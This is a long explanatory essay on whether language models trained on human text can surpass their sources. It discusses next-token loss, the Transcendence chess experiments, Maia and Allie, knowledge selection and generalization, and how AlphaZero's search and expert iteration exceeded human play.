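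Models are less impressive when the task is closer to real research. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of experiments across the natural sciences, found that some frontier models outperform human experts but are still far too inaccurate to guide laboratory work. The experts could tell which outcomes they were likely to predict correctly. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable.

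### What training actually reaches

An objective can reward an ability that no model learns. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano illustrates this in the comments on Yudkowsky's post with a version of rock-paper-scissors. You see your opponent's move in advance, but it is encrypted with RSA, a cipher that relies on the difficulty of factoring. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted message and moves at random still wins a third of the time. If training produces a player that wins a third of its games, we can't infer anything about that player's intelligence from the difficulty of perfect play.

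Another commenter agrees with Yudkowsky that the task doesn't cap out at human level but thinks he infers too much from it. The commenter argues that brains also try to predict what they will sense next, and that doing this perfectly would require understanding nearly everything in the observable universe. People would also benefit from predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but we learn very little from this about what people can do. Brains and models both have limited resources, so we should expect both to use them where each unit improves prediction the most.

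*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) describes an experiment very close to Yudkowsky's prime list. The training data was 100 million lines, each containing two primes below 100,000 and their product. One model read the primes first and learned to multiply them, though imperfectly. Another read each line backwards, so it had to predict the primes from the product. Its loss on the larger prime was 8.41, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 4,500. Ignoring the product would have given a loss of about 8.98, so the model had learned almost nothing about factoring. Once given the larger prime, it nearly always predicted the smaller one correctly.

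These products have at most ten digits, and an ordinary program can factor one in a fraction of a second by trying every prime in turn. The model didn't learn to factor them, even though doing so would have removed almost all of its loss on the primes. A likely reason is that a network can't carry out thousands of trial divisions in the computation it has for one token.

Better training wouldn't help with very large primes either. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier result that a generator working only from the text so far cannot efficiently write a number followed by its prime factors unless factoring is easy. A generator that can insert text anywhere can do this efficiently by writing the factors first and then putting their product in front. The prime list therefore shows that the objective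 has no human limit, but it is poor evidence of what a real model will learn.

Training also averages the loss over all tokens, and few of them require difficult reasoning. Suppose that one token in a million depends on a hard deduction, and that learning the deduction would raise the probability a model gives the right token from 0.001 to 0.99. The loss on that token would fall from 6.91 to 0.01, but the average would fall by only 0.0000069. One of the English models in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues had an average loss of 2.88. Cutting that model's loss on all the other tokens by 0.1% would lower its average by 0.00288, about 400 times as much as learning the deduction would.

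A network with limited capacity will therefore tend to learn common patterns before rare deductions, though it may still learn the deductions later. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would include nearly 15 million that require such deductions, and predicting these better would account for more of the remaining improvement as the easy gains ran out. Average loss is a poor guide to reasoning because a model could get much better at rare deductions while its average loss barely changed.

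### Copying people's reasoning

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that language models are predictors, that we should expect them to think very differently from people, and that they would become much smarter than people in the limit. But he argues that the loss function doesn't determine whether a model does its most useful thinking "in order to predict" what a human would say or "via predicting" it.

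Christiano suggests comparing two ways of using a model to forecast a news story. We could ask it to predict the outcome directly, or to predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second method led to better forecasts, some of the model's ability would come from copying steps that people take, which work for the model for the same reason they work for people. He thinks direct prediction is better in some ways, because models have tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, but he expects copied reasoning to be more useful for most economically relevant work.

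A model that relied on copied reasoning could apply human methods faster and to more subjects than any person, but it would have trouble going beyond the methods people had written down. Christiano expects this difficulty to stop mattering as prediction approaches perfection, because the model would then have little use for copied reasoning. But he also expects AI to transform the world well before that. If he is right, we can infer little about the most important models from the absence of a limit in theory.

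The evidence is mixed. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed scientific text still did very well on the neuroscience test. A model that reads an argument backward can hardly be following the author's steps, so it probably relies on patterns in the findings themselves. But the success of reasoning models since 2024 suggests that copying human reasoning helps, because they improved partly by writing out their reasoning, which they first learned to do from people. Reinforcement learning then changed how they reason, so their success can't show how much a model trained only to predict text would gain from copying.

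### Better than people at prediction

Language models became better than people at predicting the next token long before they could reason well. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models in two online games built from web text. In one game, 60 people guessed each next token in a passage and saw the correct answer after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, was right 56 percent of the time. A model with 125 million parameters, small even at the time, also beat every player.

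Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 percent. Some of the gap came from the unfamiliar way software splits text into tokens, since the gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words.

Since a model learns to assign probabilities rather than make a single guess, the other game tried to measure how good people's probabilities are. Each of its 54 players saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by a small version of GPT-2, and chose from 11 probabilities to show how likely each token was to be the real one. From these answers the researchers estimated a human loss, which was worse than the small GPT-2's. This estimate is much less reliable than the accuracy figures, because people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities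 and some players found the scoring hard to understand.

GPT-2 was nonetheless much worse than its human competitors at writing a coherent page. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor needs the probabilities of all of them. Knowing how common a surname is or how a particular website formats its captions improves prediction but doesn't make an essay more coherent. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model could beat people at predicting the next token and still be poor at planning.

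### What a good predictor writes

A model can also be more capable than its writing suggests. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who knows you well enough to guess which mistakes you will make. She makes those mistakes when she plays you, but that doesn't make her as error-prone as you are. Similarly, a model that accurately predicts a mediocre author will write mediocre text when we sample from it, and better prediction will make the text more faithful to that author's mediocrity.

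*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) studies recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. It proves that minimising next-token loss at a suitable network size gives a model whose passages no checker of limited size can tell apart from the training text. If the training text consists of correct derivations that a small network could check, the model will write correct derivations too. But if half of them were wrong, about half of the model's would also be wrong, because otherwise the checker could tell the difference. The proof assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, which real training may not do.

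A model trained only on human games may be able to play better chess than it normally does. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post predicts that such a model would learn to play like the world's best humans and still lose badly to Stockfish. Another replies that if the game records in the training data name the winner before the moves, we could get superhuman play by asking the model for a game that White wins.

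That reply is too optimistic. Suppose strong players find a brilliant move 1 percent of the time, and the move raises White's chance of winning from 50 percent to 90 percent. Among the games that White wins, the move then appears with this frequency:

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 0.018

A perfect predictor given that White will win would therefore play the brilliant move less than 2 percent of the time. But naming the winner nearly doubles the move's probability, so the model must have learned that the move is good. Comparing the probabilities with and without the winner's name could reveal the move, even though sampling from the model would usually miss it.

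Asking for better work in the prompt can fail for the same reason. A commenter on Nardo's post suggests that a future model might write a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, if the prompt introduced it as a proof that experts had thoroughly verified. But the people who have announced such proofs so far have been wrong, so an accurate predictor might well continue with a convincing but mistaken proof.

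It is often hard to tell whether a model lacks an ability or has one that the test failed to draw out. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at judging which of two AI research ideas would work better. The paper treats this as a failure to draw out the models' abilities properly, but models without the ability would also score at chance.

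The predictor argument therefore refutes only one of the three versions of the ceiling, the one that blames the training objective. A model can keep reducing its loss well past human ability, and base models have already beaten experts at predicting experimental results. The data limit mostly remains, because human text can contain more than its authors understood and still not bear on every question. The argument gives us more reason to expect models to write like a typical author, because predicting typical authors accurately requires it. Some of that tendency may be easy to overcome, since averaging over many authors can cancel out their individual errors.

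## Can a model trained only on human examples outperform the people who made them?

A model that averages over many authors can outperform all of them, but only under certain conditions. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) derives some of these conditions with proofs and tests them on chess.

They imagine k people, whom they call experts regardless of skill, answering questions from the same pool. Let fᵢ(y|x) be the probability that person i gives answer y to question x. The training data mixes everyone's answers in equal parts:

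f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

Each answer earns a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. R(f) is the average reward on a test for answering according to f. A model f̂ that learned from the mixture has achieved transcendence if

R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

To transcend the people who made its examples, the model has to beat the best of them on the test as a whole, though not on every question. The proofs assume that the model has unlimited data and can learn any function, so a failure to transcend can't come from too little data or too small a network.

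### Why a perfect imitator only matches the average

The ideal f̂ matches its training data exactly, so it equals f̄. Sampling from it at temperature 1 amounts to picking one of the k people at random for each question and giving that person's answer. The expected reward is therefore the average of theirs:

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

If three people would score 50, 60 and 70 on a test, their imitator would score the average, 60. The average can never be higher than the best score, so the imitator cannot outperform the best of the three.

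The proof covers single decisions, but a similar result holds for a whole game of chess if the model reads every earlier move. A perfect imitator then plays as if someone had picked one player at random before the first move and used that player for the whole game, so its expected result is roughly an average of the players' results.

The argument depends on everyone being equally likely to have answered any given question. Zhang and colleagues note that transcendence may be possible at temperature 1 without this assumption. For example, if doctors wrote most of the medical answers in the data, a model that copied the mixture would mostly copy doctors when asked about medicine.

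### Low temperature as a vote

A perfect imitator's most likely answer is the most popular one among its sources, so a temperature near zero acts as a vote in which the answer with the most votes wins, even with far less than half of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model outperforms the best person at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always giving the most popular answer would also outperform that person.

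Suppose 40 percent of chess players find the right move in each position, but a different 40 percent each time, so every player is right 40 percent of the time. The other 60 percent choose equally among three wrong moves. The right move is then twice as popular as any wrong one, so a model that always plays the most popular move is always right.

Now suppose that 30 percent find the right move and 40 percent all make the same mistake, while two other wrong moves get 15 percent each. The most popular move is now wrong every time. The table gives the chance that a perfect imitator plays the right move in each case:

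| Temperature | Errors scattered | Error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 5% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Most of the players are wrong in both cases. What decides the vote is whether they are wrong in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues prove that low-temperature sampling lets a model outperform its sources in two situations where errors don't favor any particular wrong answer. In one, a single source usually gives the best answer but sometimes picks an answer at random. The best answer is still the most likely one, so a model can outperform the only person it learned from by leaving out the random answers.

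The other situation has several specialists, each perfect in one area and guessing at random everywhere else. With ten specialists and 20 possible answers, the right answer to a question has a probability of 0.145, with 0.1 coming from the specialist who knows it and 0.045 from the guesses of the other nine. Each wrong answer has a probability of only 0.045, so the right answer wins the vote even though only one specialist knows it. But real people who don't know an answer seldom guess evenly among all the possibilities, and a common misconception could easily get more votes than the right answer.

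### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues took about a billion games that people had played on Lichess, a free chess website, between January and October 2023. They trained a separate model, each called ChessFormer, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. On rating scales like this one, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 percent of the points.

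Each ChessFormer had 50 million parameters and learned by predicting the next character in a written record of the game. It was not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. In testing, it lost the game if it produced no legal move in five attempts. It played 100 games against each of three weakened settings of Stockfish, which the researchers had rated at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by having them play other chess programs on Lichess.

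At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives the model capped at 1000 a rating of about 1450. Even at 1450, its expected score against the best players it had learned from would be about 93 percent. These two models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

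The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. The researchers took 100 games that the first model had played against the weakest Stockfish setting, and compared its low-temperature moves with those it would have played at temperature 1. By Stockfish's estimate, low temperature raised the model's average chance of winning from 37.8 to 39.95 percent, but in some positions the gain was more than five percentage points. The model chose the move Stockfish rated best 29.6 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, each blunder has a low probability, and sampling at low temperature avoids it.

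Zhang and colleagues also found that several language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures. This suggests that the models' errors in ordinary language are partly random too. But the test didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training data, so it isn't evidence of transcendence.

### Why the third model failed

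Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third training set had too little variety. They think a player rated 1000 plays like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Stronger players make fewer of the careless errors that a vote removes, and their remaining errors may come from a misunderstanding that most of them share.

As a check, the researchers measured how varied people's moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times. Their measure is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally common. The average fell as the rating cap rose, which fits their explanation. But the measure covers all moves, not just errors, so it would also fall if stronger players agreed on the right move more often while their remaining mistakes stayed just as varied. The check also leaves out most of the middle of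 the game, where positions almost never recur.

A simulation supports the general principle more cleanly. Five artificial experts sorted data into ten classes, each using a version of the correct rule with random errors added. A model trained on their labels beat the best of them when their rules differed enough and the model's temperature was low.

Another possible explanation for the chess result is the size of the network. The first two models ended up at about the same rating, although their caps were 300 points apart. A rating of 1500 may be about as well as a network of this size can play from a written record without seeing the board. If so, the third model would have stopped there however varied its data was. Zhang and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by training larger models on the same games.

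### Stronger players are harder to beat

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), published four years before *Transcendence*, introduced Maia, a family of chess models that covers a wider range of skill. Its nine neural networks predict human moves without searching ahead. Each learned from players in one band of ratings, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999, and was best at predicting players near that band.

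Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that every version of Maia plays above the level of its training games. It compares playing against the lowest version to playing against "a committee of 1100-rated players", because individual players' odd mistakes tend to average out. The project's code page, *maia chess*, gives the same explanation.

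The bots' public ratings on Lichess agree with this at the bottom of the range but not at the top. In May 2024 the lowest version was rated 1432 in blitz (fast games), 1513 in rapid and 1582 in classical (slow games), all hundreds of points above its training band. In June 2024 the version trained on the 1500 band had a rapid rating of 1662. But in April 2026 the highest version's blitz rating was 1686, more than 200 points below the players it had learned from. Training on players who were 800 points stronger had produced a bot rated only 254 points higher in blitz. The ratings were recorded two years apart, and a bot's rating depends partly on who chooses to play it, but these factors are unlikely to explain so large a shortfall.

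Shared errors probably explain some of it. Anderson and colleagues describe a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move. Maia predicts that players rated below about 1500 will choose that move, so a vote among them would choose it too. When someone makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. A vote is least likely to remove the blunders that a model can predict this well.

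Human moves still vary a lot, so a vote has room to improve on them. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Zhang's similarly named model, presents the latest version of Maia. Maia's first choice now matches the human move a record 57.1 percent of the time. Some of the remaining 43 percent must be mistakes by the players, but much of it could be choices between moves that are about equally good, and voting on those gains nothing.

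In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) suggest a different reason why imitators fall behind strong players. They accept that averaging helps the weakest Maia models, but strong players plan several moves ahead, and a network that picks a move without searching lacks that planning. The Maia version trained at the highest level kept up with that level only in bullet games, which leave people almost no time to plan. Programs that imitated top players of the board game Go also reached only the level of a middling expert.

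Jacob and colleagues tested this idea by adding a small search to Maia, with 50 simulated lines of play per move. If strong players rely more on planning, the search should improve Maia's predictions of their moves more than its predictions of weaker players' moves. At the best settings, search raised accuracy from 51.1 to 51.3 percent for the version modeling the weakest players, and from 53.2 to 54.3 percent for the version modeling the strongest. The gains are small, but they grow with the players' strength, which fits the explanation.

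Tests against people show how much of the shortfall low temperature can recover. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a 355-million-parameter model called Allie on 91 million human games. Unlike ChessFormer, Allie received the players' ratings, so the researchers could ask it to play at a chosen level. Against opponents rated 2500, who are among the top half a percent on Lichess, they compared three ways of choosing its moves:

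| Allie's method | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 2136 |
| Always playing the most likely move | 2260 |
| Searching, with more time for harder positions | 2528 |

Allie fell short of the 2500 level when asked to play at it. Choosing the most likely move recovered about a third of the shortfall, and a search averaging 50 simulated lines per move recovered the rest. The search evaluated positions using what Allie had learned from the results of human games, so it didn't need a stronger player or engine to learn from. (Other networks reach grandmaster strength without search, but they learn from the evaluations of an engine like Stockfish.) The result supports the planning explanation, because search helped much more than choosing the most likely move did. It also shows that human games contained enough information to play at this level, even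 though a network that imitated them move by move couldn't do so.

### When people know different things

In the chess experiments, all the players face much the same kind of problem, but people write ordinary text about different subjects, which gives a model more ways to outperform them. In the simulated world described earlier, Abreu and colleagues distinguish three: denoising, selection and generalization. Denoising is the vote that ChessFormer relies on. Selection means answering each question as the people who know the subject would. Generalization means combining facts from several people to answer a question that none of them could.

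Their world contains about 25,000 fictional entities and 54,500 facts connecting them. The structure comes from Wikidata, a public database, but the names are invented, so a model can't have learned any of the facts in pretraining. Simulated experts write short paragraphs stating what they believe about an entity. The researchers train a model on these paragraphs, then ask it to complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

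In the denoising experiment, every expert writes about every topic and makes independent errors. With 100 experts who each knew 20 percent of the facts, the model got more than 80 percent right at temperature 0 and close to 20 percent at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the model gives the most common answer, which is usually correct because about 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer to a typical question, while the other 80 scatter their answers among many entities of the same type. A wrong answer shared by many experts, such as a popular myth, would break this pattern, but the experiment had none.

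Selection can work even when the people who don't know an answer share a misconception. Its condition is that people write more about what they know. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that transcendence requires

E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here rₐ(x) is how well expert a answers question x, and g(a|x) is the probability that an answer to x in the training data came from a. E is the average over the test questions. The expression is positive when the better expert on a question tends to be the one who answered it in the training data.

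Suppose a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 20 percent of the time in the other's. On a test that covers both fields equally, each scores 55 percent. If each wrote 80 percent of the text about their own field, a model that imitated the text perfectly would score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76 percent, at temperature 1. If each wrote half the text in both fields, the model would score 55 percent. The model can score 76 percent without identifying which writer is the doctor, because right answers are more common in the data when each expert writes mostly about their own field.

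In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert different strengths. They also varied how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. At the loosest setting, experts wrote about areas where they knew nothing a fifth as often as about areas they knew completely. With enough experts who mostly wrote about their own areas, the model came close to perfect accuracy, even when each expert knew just 1 percent of the facts. It became less accurate as experts strayed further from those areas. On the internet, the condition that people mostly write about what they know is probably met well for tax law and badly for politics or diet, where many people write confidently about things they don't understand.

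### Answers that nobody gave

Generalization comes closest to producing something new. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a film, and another knows which award that writer won. Neither can say which award the film's writer won, but the answer follows from what they know together.

Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts for which one expert knew both halves, so that it could learn what a two-step question looks like. They then tested it on two-step questions whose halves belonged to different experts. It answered 34 percent correctly. Simple shortcuts, such as naming the most frequent entity of the right type, would have scored about 20 percent. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised the model's score to 37 percent.

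The model had learned nearly all of the single facts, so it lacked the ability to combine them. When the researchers trained it to name the intermediate entity before answering, it got more than 60 percent right. Abreu and colleagues point out that this step turns generalization into selection, because each of the two facts is known to some expert. This is also a reason why a model might go further beyond its sources by writing out its reasoning than by answering at once.

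They also offer a theory of when a model should learn to combine facts. A learner biased towards the simplest solution will do so once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than some fixed overhead for combining them, because memorising every example would then take more storage than learning the single facts and one general rule. In the experiment there were 80,000 two-step examples and about 54,500 single facts, but the model failed on most of the new questions when it had to answer immediately. Either the overhead is large or real training is much less biased towards simple solutions than the theory assumes.

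Chess models also become less reliable in positions unlike those they were trained on. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested models trained on Lichess games. Some seemed to follow the rules well, even when the researchers chose moves to provoke errors, but the same attacks succeeded much more often after an opening of random legal moves, and longer random openings increased the success rate further. Allie did better in a gentler test. Its first choice was legal in 99.9 percent of positions from random games, and in 96.6 percent of those where its king was in check. A model can therefore have learned most of the rules and still make mistakes in unusual positions, which is a problem for anyone hoping that imitation will lead to discoveries.

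### How far combining people can go

Denoising alone can let a model far outperform the people it learned from on tasks with many steps. Someone who gets each step of a 50-step proof right 90 percent of the time will complete it only about once in 200 attempts. If voting raised the success rate on each step to 99.9 percent, a model would complete the proof 95 percent of the time. It could finish work that none of its sources could realistically finish, even if it had no ideas that they lacked. This depends on people making different errors from one another at every step, because one step that most of them misunderstand would ruin the proof.

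With selection, a model can know everything that at least one person knew and wrote about often enough in its training data. No one person knows nearly that much, but all of it is still knowledge that people already have. Generalization can add conclusions that nobody has drawn, if they follow from what different people wrote, so it should go further in mathematics than in medicine.

None of the three explains how a model could find something that its sources' knowledge doesn't imply. Zhang and colleagues write that their result is evidence that a model can remove errors, but not that it can devise solutions beyond a human expert. Abreu and colleagues leave what they call skill discovery outside their framework. If a chess move wins by force but nearly every player rejects it, lowering the temperature makes an accurate imitator even less likely to play it, and raising the temperature never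 makes it the most likely choice. A program has to try the move and see what follows to find out that it wins.

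## How did AlphaZero use search to get past human play?

AlphaZero tried moves that people reject, so it could discover the ones that win. Before each move, it used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to explore possible continuations and estimate who would win. Training on the search results improved its neural network, which then guided the next search to better moves. This cycle repeated over millions of games.

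DeepMind's earlier Go programs learned partly from people. AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, started with a network that predicted human experts' moves. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and used no human games. One of their reasons was that even reliable expert data may limit the systems that learn from it.

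AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. According to DeepMind (2018), it needed four hours of training to overtake the chess program Stockfish, two hours to overtake the shogi program Elmo, and 30 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

### One search, step by step

The network takes in a board position and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each move, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win) for the player whose turn it is.

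The search builds a tree of positions connected by moves. For each move a from a position s, it stores the policy's probability P(s, a), the number of visits N(s, a), and the average value Q(s, a) of the positions it has reached through that move. It runs many simulations, each with four steps.

In selection, the program starts at the current position and follows the move with the highest score:

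score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

This is the PUCT formula. The sum is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. Q is higher for moves that have gone well so far. The other term is larger for moves that have a high probability under the policy and that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks when the search visits a move and slowly grows while the search visits others, so the search eventually tries even moves with a low probability.

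Selection continues down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree doesn't yet contain. In expansion, the program adds this position, along with the policy's probabilities for its moves. In evaluation, the network estimates the position's value, or the program uses the actual result if the game is over. In backup, the program returns along the path it took, adding one to each move's visit count and updating the move's average value. It reverses the value's sign at every step because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

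Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The policy strongly prefers A, but C is best. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every simulation through a given move return the same value, and c = 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Value returned | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Visits after 10 simulations | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Visits after 20 simulations | 8 | 2 | 10 |
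| Visits after 40 simulations | 8 | 3 | 29 |
| Share of visits after 40 | 20% | 7.5% | 72.5% |

At first all three scores are zero, and we can break the tie in favor of A, the move the policy gives the highest probability. After ten simulations the search hasn't tried C, and the scores are 0.311 for A, 0.216 for B and 0.316 for C. C now has the highest score, so the search tries it on the eleventh simulation. The value of 0.5 raises C's score well above the others, and the search chooses C for the next 28 simulations. C ends up with almost three-quarters of the visits, though the policy would have played it one time in ten.

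The search needs reasonably accurate values to do this. If C had returned −0.5 on its first visit because the network misjudged the position, the search would not have tried it again until about the 170th simulation. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds. It also mixed random noise into the policy's probabilities at the current position so that the search might try any legal move.

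A good network lets the search skip most of the game tree. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

### Training on what the search found

When the simulations end, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities:

π(a) = N(s, a)^(1/T) / Σ_b N(s, b)^(1/T)

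T is a temperature, as in a language model. For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaGo Zero used T = 1, so it chose each move with probability proportional to its visits and reached a variety of positions. After that it played the most visited move.

Each finished game supplies training examples, one for each position. An example contains the position, the search probabilities π, and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce this loss:

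L = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) ln p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term moves the value v towards the result of the game. The second moves the policy's probabilities p towards those of the search. The last term, scaled by a small constant λ, discourages very large parameters. In the example above, the second term starts at 1.86 and would fall to 0.75 if the policy matched the visit shares.

The second term of AlphaZero's loss is the cross-entropy loss that language models use in pretraining. AlphaZero's network therefore also learns by imitation, but it imitates a search that plays better than the network does alone. Training a network to imitate can produce superhuman play if what it imitates keeps improving.

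Search usually finds better moves than the policy because some moves are easier to judge after a few replies. Giving up a queen looks terrible, but a forced checkmate may be visible two moves later. Search doesn't improve on the policy in every position, since inaccurate value estimates can mislead it.

At the start of training, the network's values are random, so all the reliable information comes from finished games. The network probably first learns reliable values for positions near the end, where the result is almost settled. The search can then use these values to evaluate slightly earlier positions, and the network's values gradually become reliable for positions closer to the opening.

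### Why the gains compound

The general name for this loop is expert iteration. Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced it in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), where they call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert, and the improved apprentice then guides the search of a new expert. DeepMind developed its version independently.

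The apprentice's gain in each round depends on how much stronger the expert is and how much of that difference the apprentice learns. If search adds 300 rating points and the network learns two-thirds of the improvement, the network gains 200 points. The expert's strength limits what the apprentice can learn in one round, but the limit rises because the next expert is stronger. The loop stalls if search stops improving on the network's choices or the network cannot learn the improvement.

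Anthony and colleagues tested this on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They began with a tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move without a neural network. A network trained to imitate the search played about as well, winning 87 of 162 games against it.

On its own, the network was only a faster copy of the original search. They then used it to guide a new search, which won 97 percent of its games against the original. The network halved the search's speed, but this mattered little, because doubling the simulations in the original search gave it a win rate of only 56 percent. As the loop continued, later networks easily outperformed earlier experts without using search, as those experts had.

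Anthony and colleagues also found that visit shares were better training targets than the single move the search chose. Networks trained on either target predicted the search's moves about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 rating points stronger. Visit shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so training can focus on positions where the choice matters.

AlphaGo Zero's training loop used about 100,000 times as much computation. Its first full run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. A new network took over generating games only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 test games against the current best network.

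### Human games against self-play

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games from KGS, an online Go server. They used both networks with search, so the two players differed mainly in their training data.

The human-trained network correctly predicted 54.3 percent of moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49.0 percent for the self-play network after three days of training and 51.3 percent for a larger self-play network after 40 days. But the self-play program beat the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

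The self-play network was also better at predicting who would win the professional games. Its mean squared error was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network, according to the paper's table, although the main text has the reverse. If the table is right, the self-play network was better at judging which positions win, even though it was worse at predicting which moves people choose.

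Adding search to a human-trained network was therefore not enough to match self-play. The KGS games were played by amateurs, which weakens the comparison, because a network trained on stronger players' games might have done better. It would still have learned from a fixed set of examples, while the self-play network's examples improved as the network did.

AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. It discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. Human beginners learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences, early on, but AlphaGo Zero learned to play them only much later in training.

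AlphaGo Master, an intermediate program, is closer to a language model because it started from human games. It then trained by the same reinforcement learning method as AlphaGo Zero and still surpassed human players, winning all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals in January 2017.

A later version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Master had first learned from human games, but it also used hand-designed inputs and an older way of evaluating positions, so we can't tell from the match how much, if at all, the human games held it back.

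### What the network keeps without search

AlphaGo Zero needed search to play as well as it did. With five seconds per move it was rated 5,185, while its network alone, always playing the most probable move, was rated 3,055. That is slightly below the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, rated 3,144, and almost 700 points below the one that beat Lee Sedol. Under the rating formula, the 2,130-point gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, although such formulas are unreliable for gaps this large.

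AlphaGo Zero's training loop made both the network and the search much stronger, but the network alone was still much weaker than the program that beat the world's top player. Most of the superhuman strength came from combining the network with search. This bears on the hope that a language model could train on the results of search and then work without it.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured the same difference in chess. Their paper, first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, includes a tournament with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses the same general method:

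| Program | Policy only | Value only | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added roughly 570 to 690 points to the policies. The value networks did better than the policies, perhaps because choosing a move by value means evaluating the position after each legal move, which is very shallow lookahead.

Ruoss and colleagues then tested how much of a search a larger network could learn. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which gave about 15 billion examples. They used the human games only as a source of realistic positions. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, a transformer evaluated each legal move and chose the one with the highest estimate.

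The largest model, with 270 million parameters, scored 2299 in the tournament. Its teacher, which spent 50 milliseconds searching each legal move, scored 2711. In fast games on Lichess, the model was rated 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. The gap is partly because people and programs mostly play in separate pools. Stockfish also gave the model some help in positions that were already won, where it might otherwise have failed to finish the game.

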